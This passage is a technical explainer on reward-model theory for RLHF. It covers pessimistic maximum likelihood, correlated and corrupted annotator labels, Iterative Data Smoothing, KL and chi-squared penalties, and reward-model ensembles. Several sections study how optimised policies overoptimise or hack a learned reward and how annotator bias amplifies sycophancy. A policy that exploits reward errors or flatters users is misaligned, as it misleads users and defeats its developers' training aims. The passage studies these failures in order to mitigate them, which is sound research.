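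For a 1,000-word response, the estimated advantage over a 100-word one is 4.5 and the penalty is 0.85, so the policy writes as much as it can. Both numbers grow in proportion to length, so the penalty stays smaller than the advantage however long the response is. More comparisons of the same two lengths reduce the penalty further. Annotators would quickly expose the mistake if they compared some of the policy's long responses with shorter ones.

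Neural reward models are not linear in their parameters, and the theorem for nonlinear rewards, in Appendix A of the 2023 paper, contains the error term described earlier that does not shrink with more data. That term may come more from the proof than from the method. Zhu and colleagues also show that, with unlimited data, the true parameter minimises the loss even for a nonlinear reward, as long as the family contains the true reward. The expected loss equals an amount that no model can reduce plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, which is zero at the true parameter. However, other parameters may reach the same minimum, and a training run may stop before reaching it.

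The guarantee also assumes that the features stay fixed. In InstructGPT, reward training changed the features as well as the final weights, so both were fitted to the same preference labels. A covariance matrix computed from the finished network does not account for the fitting of the features, so the confidence interval is likely to be too narrow. Zhu and colleagues list slowly changing features among their open problems.

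### Independent comparisons

Lemma 3.1 treats each verdict as an independent draw, given the pairs, but verdicts from the same person usually reflect that person's tastes. Suppose ten annotators each judge 100 pairs that differ in padding, and because the annotators disagree about padding, any two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, times as large as for independent verdicts. The thousand comparisons therefore carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the penalty should be about 2.4 times as large.

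A developer can check whether the verdicts are independent by refitting the reward several times, leaving out one annotator each time. If the estimates move by more than the interval allows, the verdicts are not independent, and the number of annotators matters more than the number of comparisons.

### Biased and corrupted verdicts

A bias that most annotators share is harder to detect. Pessimism doesn't correct it either, because the penalty depends on which pairs annotators compared, not on which responses they preferred. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse one such bias in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. If annotators favour agreement, the learned reward favours it too, and optimisation makes it more common. Shapira et al. prove that a behaviour becomes more frequent under a KL penalty exactly when it is positively correlated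 with exp(r̂/β) among the starting policy's responses.

The effect can be large. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its responses, and the learned reward is 0.5 higher for those responses than for the rest. At β = 0.25, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share to 76%. If annotators had compared responses that agree with responses that correct the belief 10,000 times, the penalty at k = 3 would be only 0.03, so pessimism would lower the reward advantage to 0.47 and the share to about 74%.

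Held-out verdicts from the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because they share the bias and the model would predict them well. To detect it, a developer would need questions with known answers, or verdicts from people who know the subject better. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that reduces the reward for agreement just enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. This can help a great deal, but someone must first identify the bias and label the responses that show it.

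Scattered bad labels are easier to handle. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) adds a separate noise term to the Bradley-Terry model for each comparison, so that the fit can treat a few labels as errors. It combines this with pessimistic MLE because the noise terms alone do not prevent overfitting to limited data. A bias shared by most annotators would probably remain in the fitted reward, since it looks like a genuine preference.

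Even with robust methods, corruption can leave an error that more data do not remove. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary may alter a fraction ε of the data. The bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as the dataset grows and another, proportional to √ε, that doesn't. Reducing corruption from 4% to 1% halves the second term. Earlier work on RLHF with a single learner found the same dependence on ε. The known lower bounds are proportional to ε itself and assume that the data cover every policy, so a smaller error may still be possible.

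Annotators may also deliberately misreport their preferences to steer the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine an existing pessimistic method that maximises the average reward across annotators. They construct a case in which one annotator disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The resulting policy can have almost no value on average, although another policy comes close to the maximum possible value. This happens even when there are many comparisons and every confidence interval is narrow.

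Their remedy fits a separate reward and confidence set for each annotator, takes the median of each reward weight across annotators, and then values policies pessimistically. One annotator can move a median only slightly. Under an extra assumption about which average feature vectors the policies can reach, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

√(d/m) + κ · m · √(d/n),

where m is the number of annotators, n is the number of comparisons from each, and κ measures how well each annotator's data cover the best policy. The first term shrinks only with more annotators. With 10 features it takes 1,000 of them to bring it down to 0.1, and with κ = 1 each would have to judge about a billion pairs before the second term was equally small.

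## Bandit simulations, and label smoothing as an alternative

Zhu and colleagues tested pessimistic MLE in a small simulation in 2023, and it behaved as the theory predicts. In a second simulation in the 2024 paper, it failed in much the same way as plain maximum likelihood.

### The 2023 simulation

The first simulation uses the four-option example, in which padding lowers the reward but only one comparison measures its effect. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, n, from 10 to 500 and repeated the simulation 100 times at each size. The error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy based on it still performed poorly. The suboptimality of the pessimistic policy, which used the same estimate, shrank towards zero.

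Rare comparisons count for little in the error measure, so the estimate can improve while the greedy policy does not. After an unlucky verdict, the estimated weight on padding is too high by about 2.36. This contributes only 2.36/√n to the error, or 0.11 at n = 500, but the greedy policy still picks a padded response.

The pessimistic policy's success depends on the reference vector v. The proof for this example measures coverage with v = 0, which is also the feature vector of a₃. Following the paper's rule of thumb would instead set v to the feature vector of a₂, the only option that appears in every comparison. With n = 1,000 and k = 3, the procedure would then pick a₁ or a₂ regardless of the verdict on padding, and its suboptimality would be at least 1.

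### The 2024 simulation

The second simulation extends the three-option example to 10 and 20 options, with 60 comparisons in total. Zhu and colleagues fitted the rewards by stochastic gradient descent over many passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.01, and tracked the expected loss averaged over all pairs. They then computed the best policy for different KL penalty strengths, starting from a policy that picks every option equally often.

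Plain and pessimistic MLE both overfitted and both overoptimised, meaning the true reward fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) did neither and reached the best reward at high KL divergence.

Pessimistic MLE lowers rewards on purpose and does not try to predict verdicts, so the overfitting is not a serious objection to it. The overoptimisation is a serious objection, because the method's whole purpose is to prevent it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the unbounded rewards might be the cause, since the guarantee requires a bounded family. This is plausible, but they do not report a run with bounded rewards to test it.

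They also ran only one random seed and note that the results depend heavily on the sample. Plain MLE probably did not fail by chance, because if each option other than the first two meets option 1 once, at least one of them beats option 1 in 92% of datasets with 10 options and in 99.6% with 20. But a single run cannot show how often pessimistic MLE fails.

### Penalties that nearly cancel

The 2024 paper's penalty formula has a separate problem. As noted earlier, it uses no reference vector, and on the three-option data it lowers options 1 and 3 by almost the same amount. A calculation not found in the paper shows why. With K options and n comparisons, the small ε that the formula adds to the diagonal of the scaled Laplacian makes the penalty on option j equal to

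√( (1/(Kε) + cⱼ) / n ),

where cⱼ is the part that depends on how well the comparisons measure option j.

On the three-option data with ε = 0.000001, 1/(Kε) is about 333,333, while c is about 111 for option 1 and 445 for option 3. The gap between the two c values is small compared with 333,333, so the penalties differ by only 0.009. With option 1 as the reference, the shared 1/(Kε) term cancels before the square root is taken, and the penalties on the same data differ by 1 (at k = 1).

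Bounding the rewards would not be enough to fix this, because the penalties would have to be about 220 times larger to overturn option 3's bounded lead of 2. The problem remains with more options. In an example with 10 options and 60 comparisons, 52 comparisons are between options 1 and 2, and each of the other eight options is compared with option 1 once. The penalties on option 1 and one of those eight then differ by 0.010 at ε = 0.000001, and by at most about 0.37 at any ε.

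The calculation makes the 2024 result weak evidence against the 2023 paper's procedure, which subtracts a reference vector. It does not show why the published run failed, because Zhu and colleagues describe ε only as a small constant and do not specify how the 60 comparisons were spread over the options.

### Early stopping as implicit pessimism

Developers often train a reward model for only one or two passes through the data. Zhu and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why this works. If all rewards start equal, after one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, the reward gap between two options is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses).

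Suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with option 3. The net wins are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. The greedy policy picks option 1, although full maximum likelihood would put option 3 infinitely far ahead. An option with one comparison can have at most one net win, so it cannot overtake an option with hundreds of net wins.

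This rule is crude because it favours frequently compared options even when the evidence for another option is strong. An option that wins 90 of 100 comparisons has 80 net wins, and one that wins 600 of 1,000 has 200. If their opponents are equally good, the first option is clearly better, with an estimated lead over those opponents of 2.2 compared with 0.4 for the second, but one gradient step still ranks it lower. A pass through a real dataset contains many gradient steps, so the theorem is only a rough guide to the result.

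### Iterative Data Smoothing

IDS tries to keep this protection while training for longer. It changes the labels along with the rewards. Each comparison i, between options aᵢ and aᵢ′, starts with a label yᵢ of 1 if annotators preferred aᵢ and 0 if they preferred aᵢ′. Every round then makes two updates:

- θ ← θ − α · (gradient of the cross-entropy loss with the current labels)
- yᵢ ← (1 − β) · yᵢ + β · pᵢ

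Here pᵢ is the probability that aᵢ beats aᵢ′ under the updated rewards, and α and β are step sizes. The second update moves each label part of the way from the recorded preference towards the model's prediction. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's probabilities instead of hard labels.

Every label moves at the same rate, β, but a pair's reward gap moves at a rate of about α · n(a, a′)/n, where n(a, a′) is how many of the n comparisons include that pair. In the three-option data, the gap between options 1 and 2 therefore moves a thousand times faster than the gap between options 1 and 3. For options 1 and 2, the rewards can fit the verdicts before the labels change much. For options 1 and 3, the predicted probability stays near one half while the label moves towards it. Once the label is also near one half, the comparison no longer widens the reward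 gap.

This requires β to lie between the two rates:

α · l/n ≪ β ≪ α · m/n,

where pairs with at most l comparisons count as rare and those with at least m as well covered. With l = 1 and m = 1,000, β has to be well above a thousandth of α and well below α itself.

Theorem 3.3 of the paper makes part of this precise. It replaces the updates with differential equations for a single pair with N comparisons, of which the first option won a share μ. If training stops at a time T with βT ≤ ε, where ε is small and αNT is large, the predicted win probability differs from μ by at most

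max{ 2(1 − exp(−ε)), exp(−μ(1 − μ)αNT) }.

With N = 1,000, μ = 0.73, αT = 0.03 and βT = 0.001, this is about 0.003, so the model has learned the pair almost perfectly. Over the same time, the reward gap of a pair with one comparison can grow by at most 0.015.

Updating the labels has almost no effect on this result. The theorem also shows, by an argument that does not depend on N, that at time T y is still at least exp(−ε), which is 0.999 here, so the label of the rare pair has barely changed. Its reward gap is small because training stopped early, and it would be just as small with β = 0. Updating the labels makes a difference only if training continues.

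### Where longer training leads

Theorem 3.3 also states that the differential equations have only one stationary point, at which the two rewards are equal and the label is one half. Theorem B.1, in the appendix, states the same for IDS with any number of options. If this is right, training for long enough erases everything learned from the comparisons, and the result depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues also describe a variant that weights each comparison by the model's confidence in it, for which the true rewards are a stationary point. This variant overfitted and did worse than IDS in preliminary experiments.

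However, the stationary-point result does not match the algorithm as printed. In the equations, comparisons that the first option won have the label y, and those it lost have the label 1 − y. As y approaches the predicted probability p, the label for losses approaches 1 − p, whereas in the printed algorithm both labels approach p. Once both labels equal p, the gradient is zero for any p, so any set of rewards can be a stationary point.

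One can work out where the printed algorithm ends up if the steps are small and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let xᵢ be the feature difference in comparison i. A step changes θ by (α/n) · Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ and changes each label by −β(yᵢ − pᵢ), so the quantity

θ + (α/(nβ)) · Σ yᵢxᵢ

stays constant. At the end every label equals its prediction. Comparing the start with the end gives the condition for the minimum of

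(total loss on the original verdicts) + (nβ/2α) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the starting parameter. Under these conditions IDS is therefore equivalent to quadratic regularisation towards the starting rewards. The step sizes still matter, because their ratio sets the strength of the regularisation, but stopping early is no longer essential.

These are the final rewards on the three-option data after the unlucky verdict, with all rewards starting at zero:

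| β/α | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.49 | option 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | −0.52 | 0.06 | option 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 | option 1 |

The choice changes at a ratio of about 0.0015, just above the lower limit of 0.001 from the two-rate condition. At a ratio of 1, the upper limit, the choice is right, but the gap between options 1 and 2 is 0.31 instead of 1.

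IDS gets this example right because option 1 rises above the common starting reward by beating option 2, while option 3 stays close to that reward. A pessimistic penalty can push an uncertain option below the starting reward, but IDS cannot. Suppose options 1 and 2 are equally good and both are better than option 3. If the thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 split evenly, neither rises above the starting reward. If option 3 then wins its one comparison with option 1, IDS ranks option 3 first at every ratio of step sizes, although its lead is only 0.07 at β/α = 0.01. Pessimistic MLE with option 1 as the reference rejects option 3 if k is large enough.

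The same problem arises in the four-option example from the 2023 simulation. If the padded response a₂ wins its only comparison with a₃, IDS gives padding a small positive weight at any ratio of step sizes. Options a₁ and a₄ differ only in padding, so a₁ scores slightly higher, and the greedy policy never picks a₄, the best option. One step of gradient descent has the same effect, so both methods fail on the same 27% of datasets as plain maximum likelihood. A KL penalty would make the failure less severe, because a policy that starts out picking two responses equally often will still pick them almost equally often if their rewards are almost equal.

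### Experiments with language models

IDS is attractive mainly because it works with any reward model, whereas computing a confidence interval for a neural network is difficult and computationally intensive. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the Helpfulness and Harmlessness (HH) dataset of human comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, served as the true reward. They sampled new verdicts from it with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on them. They then optimised a 125-million-parameter language model against each of these models.

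Plain MLE began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss under IDS fell and then levelled off. The policy training used the version of each reward model with the lowest evaluation loss. Under plain MLE, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, while under IDS it kept rising. Since choosing the version with the lowest loss gave plain MLE the benefit of early stopping too, this is the best evidence that IDS adds something beyond early stopping.

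They repeated the experiment on TLDR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. Plain MLE lost much less test accuracy there than on HH, but the policies still differed clearly in true reward. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how robust they are to optimisation.

The label step size in these experiments was β = 0.7. After three updates, the original verdict accounts for only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of a comparison's label, and the model's own predictions make up the rest. If those predictions are bad after the first pass, later passes reinforce them. Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint on a validation set at the end of each pass, because bad labels in one pass could harm the model. This is another form of early stopping, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the label updates. The experiments also did not include pessimistic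 MLE, so they do not show which method is better for neural reward models.

The models are very small by current standards, and it is unclear whether any other group has repeated the experiments. Later work on reward models has used a simpler method, fixed label smoothing, which changes every label by the same amount before training. For example, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) includes label smoothing among its baselines as a way to protect against noisy labels.

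Fixed smoothing treats rare and common pairs the same. If it changes every label of 1 to 0.9 and every label of 0 to 0.1, the fitted lead of option 3 over option 1 after one lucky win is log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. The lead of option 1 over option 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.78. Option 3 still ranks first, so fixed smoothing acts more like a bound on the rewards than like pessimism.

Label smoothing can still make a reward model more accurate. *GRAM* (2025) trains a generative reward model, a language model that judges which of two responses is better. On the paper's two measures, standard label smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% and from 82.1% to 82.5%. The paper's own version of smoothing, which is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry fit with an added regularisation term, reached 70.6% and 83.6%. These figures measure how often the model picks the better response, and the TLDR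 results suggest that they poorly predict what happens when a policy is optimised against the model.

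## Whether a penalty on departing from the starting policy is enough

Developers who optimise a language model against a learned reward usually add a KL penalty, which penalises moves towards an overrated response. If this penalty were enough, confidence intervals would be unnecessary. Some theorems from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the penalty is enough, while others from the same period support pessimism. The theorems differ mostly in how strong the penalty is and what counts as a loss.

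The theorems apply the earlier KL-penalised objective to the true reward:

J_η(π) = E[r*(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π₀),

where η is 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. Regularised regret is the amount by which a policy's J_η falls short of the highest possible. The bandit papers scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If rewards span a range R instead, R/β plays the role of η. For rewards between −2 and 2 with β = 0.1, for example, η is effectively 40.

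### Guarantees without pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, fit the reward by maximum likelihood and put the estimate straight into the earlier closed form:

π̂(a) = π₀(a) · exp(η r̂(a)) / Z.

They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimate unchanged. Unlike the greedy policy of the earlier sections, it gives some probability to every response that π₀ can produce, so "plug-in policy" is a clearer name.

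The proof relies on this policy being unable to move far from π₀. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(η r̂(a)) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z, which is an average of such terms. The ratio π̂(a)/π₀(a) is therefore between exp(−η) and exp(η). At η = 1, no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as under π₀.

The regularised regret is at most η times the average squared error of the reward. This average is over responses from an intermediate policy, built from a reward somewhere between the estimate and the truth. The comparisons only limit the error on responses like those in the data, but the intermediate policy also stays within a factor exp(η) of π₀. Changing from one average to the other costs at most that factor for each response in a pair. With N candidate rewards, a regularised regret of at most ε then requires

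n ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons. C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π₀, and it is 1 if annotators compared exactly such pairs.

The factor 6η · exp(2η + 1) is about 120 at η = 1, 1.8 million at η = 5 and 79 billion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues ran simulations only at η = 1, with six options and online data, and the plug-in policy did almost as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. They did not compare the plug-in policy with pessimism on a fixed dataset, where a weak penalty would matter most.

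Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, avoid the exponential factor in a related problem. They treat training as a game between two policies, in which the payoff can be how often annotators prefer one policy's responses to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Their method estimates the payoffs by least squares and solves the estimated game with no allowance for uncertainty. The sum of what the two players could still gain by changing is at most of order

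(η + η³) · C_uni · log(N/δ) / n.

At η = 10 the first factor is about 1,000, whereas exp(2η) is 485 million. But C_uni is small only if the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with every other policy. If some response makes up a thousandth of the data and its payoffs cannot be inferred from those of other responses, C_uni is at least 1,000. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak in the case pessimism is meant for. Earlier work showed that two-player games need this kind of coverage with any method, so pessimism helps less in them than in a bandit.

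### When pessimism still matters

Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factors are necessary. A calculation not in their paper shows that the plug-in policy cannot avoid them entirely. Suppose response a is worth 1 and response b is worth 0, and the only other candidate reward swaps these values. The starting policy picks b with probability exp(−η), and annotators compare n = exp(η)/2 pairs drawn from it. On average, one pair contains both responses. There is exactly one such pair with probability about 0.37, and b wins it with probability about 0.27, so the chance of both is about 0.10.

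In that case, maximum likelihood chooses the wrong reward. The factor exp(η) cancels the low starting probability of b, and the plug-in policy picks b half the time. At η = 10 this happens in a tenth of datasets with about 11,000 comparisons, and the regularised regret is 0.93. Pessimism with a as the reference gives b almost no probability. The number of comparisons the plug-in policy needs can therefore grow at least as fast as exp(η), though perhaps not as fast as exp(2η).

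Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that pessimism avoids the exponential factor. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward and puts the result into the same closed form. It needs about

η · D² · log N / ε

records, where D² measures how well the data cover the best policy under J_η. For linear rewards, D² is the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over that policy's responses, where φ is a response's feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. Their main analysis uses numerical rewards, and an appendix extends it to comparisons.

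The proof starts from the same average squared error under an intermediate policy. Without pessimism, that policy may favour overrated responses, so the data have to cover them too. With pessimism, every error Δ (the lowered estimate minus the true reward) is zero or negative. Moving from the best regularised policy towards the learned one then takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error can only fall along the way. Formally, its rate of change is

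η · ( E[Δ³] − E[Δ²] · E[Δ] ),

which is never positive when Δ ≤ 0. The error under the best regularised policy is therefore an upper bound, and only that policy needs good coverage.

How strong the KL penalty must be to replace pessimism depends on how likely the starting policy is to produce overrated responses. Suppose these have a combined starting probability q, and their estimated rewards exceed all the others by h. Under the plug-in policy they make up more than half of the output once

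η · h > log((1 − q)/q).

The threshold is 9.2 when q is 0.0001, 4.6 when q is 0.01, and 0.85 when q is 0.3. A single rare overrated response does damage only if the penalty is very weak, but many of them together can do damage under a stronger penalty. In language-model data, almost every response appears in only one comparison, so overrated responses can make up a large share of the starting policy's output.

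When η is around 1 or below, the policy changes so little that pessimism makes little difference. Between about 1 and the threshold, pessimism helps mainly with small errors. Beyond the threshold, the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy from favouring the overrated responses.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out what pessimism achieves at every penalty strength. They study S prompts with A options each, again with numerical rewards. C* is the largest factor by which the best regularised policy raises any option's probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regularised regret of KL-PCB is

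- ηSAC*/n while η is below √(n/(SAC*)),
- √(SAC*/n) when η is above it.

They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. With one prompt, ten options, C* = 5 and n = 5,000, the change comes at η = 10. The regret is of order 0.02 at η = 2 and 0.1 at η = 10, and stays there as the penalty weakens further.

The factor A does not appear in the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues for bandits without a KL penalty. It arises here because the best regularised policy divides its probability among all equally good options instead of picking one. If the starting policy is uniform and a third of the options are equally good, C* is only about 3, no matter how many options there are to learn about.

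The KL penalty can also be reversed to KL(π₀‖π), called forward KL, which mainly penalises a policy for dropping responses that the starting policy produces. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) combine forward KL with pessimism in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. They prove that the number of records needed grows like 1/ε when the data cover the best regularised policy, and that a weak penalty brings back the slower 1/ε² rate.

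Forward KL on its own protects poorly against rare responses. The best policy under it is

π(a) = π₀(a) / ( η · (λ − r̂(a)) ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose response b has a starting probability of 0.001 and an estimate of 1, while the alternative has an estimate of 0. At η = 2, forward KL raises the probability of b to about one half, while the ordinary KL penalty raises it to 0.7%. Making b even rarer hardly helps, because its probability under forward KL approaches 1 − 1/η, not zero.

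### Regularised regret and true reward

The guarantees above limit regularised regret, while the guarantee for pessimistic MLE limits the loss of true reward. A policy can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. Suppose the good response has true reward 1 and the bad one 0, and the starting policy picks the good one 1% of the time. At η = 1, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Probability of the good response | Loss of true reward | Regularised regret |
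|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| Best regularised policy | 0.027 | 0.973 | 0 |
| Always the good response | 1 | 0 | 3.62 |

Leaving the starting policy untrained gives a regularised regret of only 0.007 here. The policy with the highest true reward has by far the largest regularised regret, because moving all the probability to a response that started at 1% incurs a penalty of log 100, or 4.6.

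Measuring regularised regret also explains the faster rates, because the regularised objective is flat near its maximum and small errors in the estimated reward barely lower it. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, the true gap in reward is 1, and η is 1. If the estimated gap is 0.9, the plug-in policy has a regularised regret of 0.0010, and its true reward is 0.020 below that of the best regularised policy. With an estimate of 0.95, the regularised regret falls to a quarter, but the shortfall in true reward only halves.

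A guarantee on regularised regret still says something about true reward. For any policy π,

(true reward of π) − (true reward of π̂) ≤ (regularised regret of π̂) + (1/η) · KL(π‖π₀).

The last term comes from the KL penalty, and more data do not reduce it. Lowering it requires a larger η, which makes the guarantee for the plug-in policy much worse. In the example, even a learner who knows the rewards needs an η of 6.8 to pick the good response 90% of the time. At that value, exp(2η) is about 790,000. If the good response were better by only 0.1, η would have to be 68, and exp(2η) would be about 10⁵⁹.

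Wu and colleagues' theorem is therefore useful when the developer wants a policy close to the starting one for its own sake, perhaps to keep the writing fluent. If the developer wants high true reward and uses the KL penalty only to prevent overoptimisation, the theorem gives little reason to drop pessimism.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and that a different penalty can make the policy pessimistic without a separate confidence interval. They maximise

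E[r̂(a)] − β · C(π), where C(π) = E[π(a)/π₀(a)],

with both averages over responses from π. C(π) is 1 if π equals π₀, and otherwise it is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence between them, as they define it.

The penalty works because C(π) limits how much a reward error can distort the policy's estimated value. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the reward on responses from π₀, after fixing the overall level. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated value of π is wrong by at most e·√C(π), which is never more than βC(π) + e²/(4β). So

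(true value of π) ≥ E[r̂(a)] − β · C(π) − e²/(4β).

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the chi-squared objective maximises a lower bound on true reward, just as pessimistic MLE does with its own bound. The chosen policy's true reward is therefore at most 2βC(π) + e²/(2β) below that of any other policy π. With e = 0.05 and C(π) = 4, this shortfall bound is smallest at β = 0.0125, where it equals 0.2.

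The KL divergence does not track the error in this way. If a policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that π₀ produces with probability p, that response contributes 0.5·log(0.5/p) to the KL divergence and 0.25/p to C(π).

| Starting probability p | Contribution to KL | Contribution to C(π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 3.11 | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 4.26 | 2,500 |

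Making the response ten times rarer under π₀ adds only 1.15 to the KL divergence but multiplies the response's contribution to the chi-squared divergence by ten. If the compared pairs come from π₀, the response also appears in a tenth as many comparisons, so the variance of its estimated reward is about ten times as large. The chi-squared penalty therefore grows at the same rate as the variance.

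The resulting policies differ just as much. If a response has a starting probability of p = 0.001 and an estimated reward of 1, and the alternative has an estimated reward of 0, then at β = 0.1 the KL penalty lets the response's probability rise to 96%, while the chi-squared penalty holds it at 0.6%. In general, the KL penalty lets a response become up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the starting policy, where R is the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that their chi-squared penalty limits this factor to about 1 + R/β.

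χPO builds the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π(a)/π₀(a)) as the reward of response a, up to a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), and clips large differences in the implied reward. The log z term corresponds to a KL penalty added to the chi-squared one. Without the KL penalty, the best policy could give some responses zero probability, and their rewards could not be recovered from it. The KL penalty can be arbitrarily small without changing the guarantee.

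Their main theorem concerns true reward. For a comparison policy π and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order

V · exp(2R) · √( C(π) · log(M/δ) / n ),

where M is the number of candidate policies and V limits the differences in implied reward. As with pessimistic MLE, only the policy used for comparison needs good coverage. The bound is exponential in the reward range R, a cost of the Bradley-Terry model discussed earlier, but no longer in R/β. If the developer does not know C(π) when choosing β, the guarantee contains C(π) instead of its square root. For C(π) = 100, this makes it ten times weaker.

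Zhao and colleagues prove that, for chi-squared and similar penalties, the plug-in policy has low regularised regret without pessimism or any condition on coverage. In their simulations, coverage affected the regret under KL but hardly at all under chi-squared once there were enough data. Coverage still matters for true reward, however. If the response with p = 0.001 were worth 1, the best policy under the chi-squared objective at β = 0.1 would still pick it only 0.6% of the time. That policy would have zero regularised regret but lose 0.994 of true reward.

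The limit on the ratio is also very tight for long texts. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become at most about 11 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. For a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the probability of each token can rise by only 1.2% on average.

### Rare responses and rare comparisons

The chi-squared argument assumes that both responses in each pair come from the starting policy π₀, so responses that π₀ rarely produces are rarely compared. In practice, a developer may use comparisons of responses from other models, or may have trained the starting policy further since collecting the comparisons. Neither KL nor chi-squared then measures how uncertain a reward is, because neither depends on the number of comparisons.

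Suppose the starting policy picks each option in the three-option dataset a third of the time. After option 3 wins its only comparison, the bounded reward estimates are 0, −1 and 2. At β = 1, the KL penalty gives option 3 a probability of 84%, and the chi-squared penalty gives it 61%. At β = 0.1, both give it almost 100%. Strengthening either penalty moves this probability towards one third but never below it, because option 3 has the highest estimated reward. If pessimistic MLE first lowers option 3's estimated reward below option 1's, the policy with a KL penalty picks option 1 more often than option 3.

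The chi-squared penalty is too cautious in the opposite case, when annotators have often compared a response that the starting policy rarely produces. Suppose annotators compared a response from a better model with the starting policy's usual response 1,000 times and preferred it 73% of the time. Its estimated advantage is 1 and its pessimistic penalty is only about 0.1 at k = 3, so pessimistic MLE picks it. If the starting policy produces the response with probability 0.1%, optimising with the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 raises that probability only to 0.6%. Replacing π₀ in the chi-squared penalty with the distribution of responses that annotators actually compared could reduce this problem.

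That change would still not account for what responses have in common. In the four-option example, the penalty would treat a₄ as unknown, although comparisons of other options measure its advantage well. Huang and colleagues note that some other methods have guarantees that use this shared structure, but that their own proof technique does not seem able to provide such a guarantee.

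## Penalising the estimated uncertainty of neural reward models

Neural reward models have no exact confidence interval, because training changes their features as well as the final weights. Developers can still estimate the uncertainty in each reward, subtract a penalty based on it and optimise the penalised reward. This prevents overoptimisation only if the penalty is large where the estimated reward is too high.

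### Disagreement within an ensemble

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

- mean optimisation uses the average score, μ̂
- worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses μ̂ − λσ̂², where σ̂² is the variance of the scores and the developer chooses λ.

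The experiments used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, with and without 25% label noise. In best-of-N sampling, the two pessimistic rules almost eliminated overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, illustrate the rules with ten models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two give it a low one. Suppose the high scores are 2 and the low ones are −1, so that the mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 1.6. If all ten models give another response a score of 1, mean optimisation ranks the suspect response higher. Worst-case optimisation ranks the other response higher, as does uncertainty-weighted optimisation if λ is above 0.25.

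An ensemble of K models takes K times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Sharing one frozen network and training only several small output heads takes less compute, but the heads then depend on the same features. Averaging the weights of several models into one also reduces the compute needed to run them, but leaves no disagreement to measure.

The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

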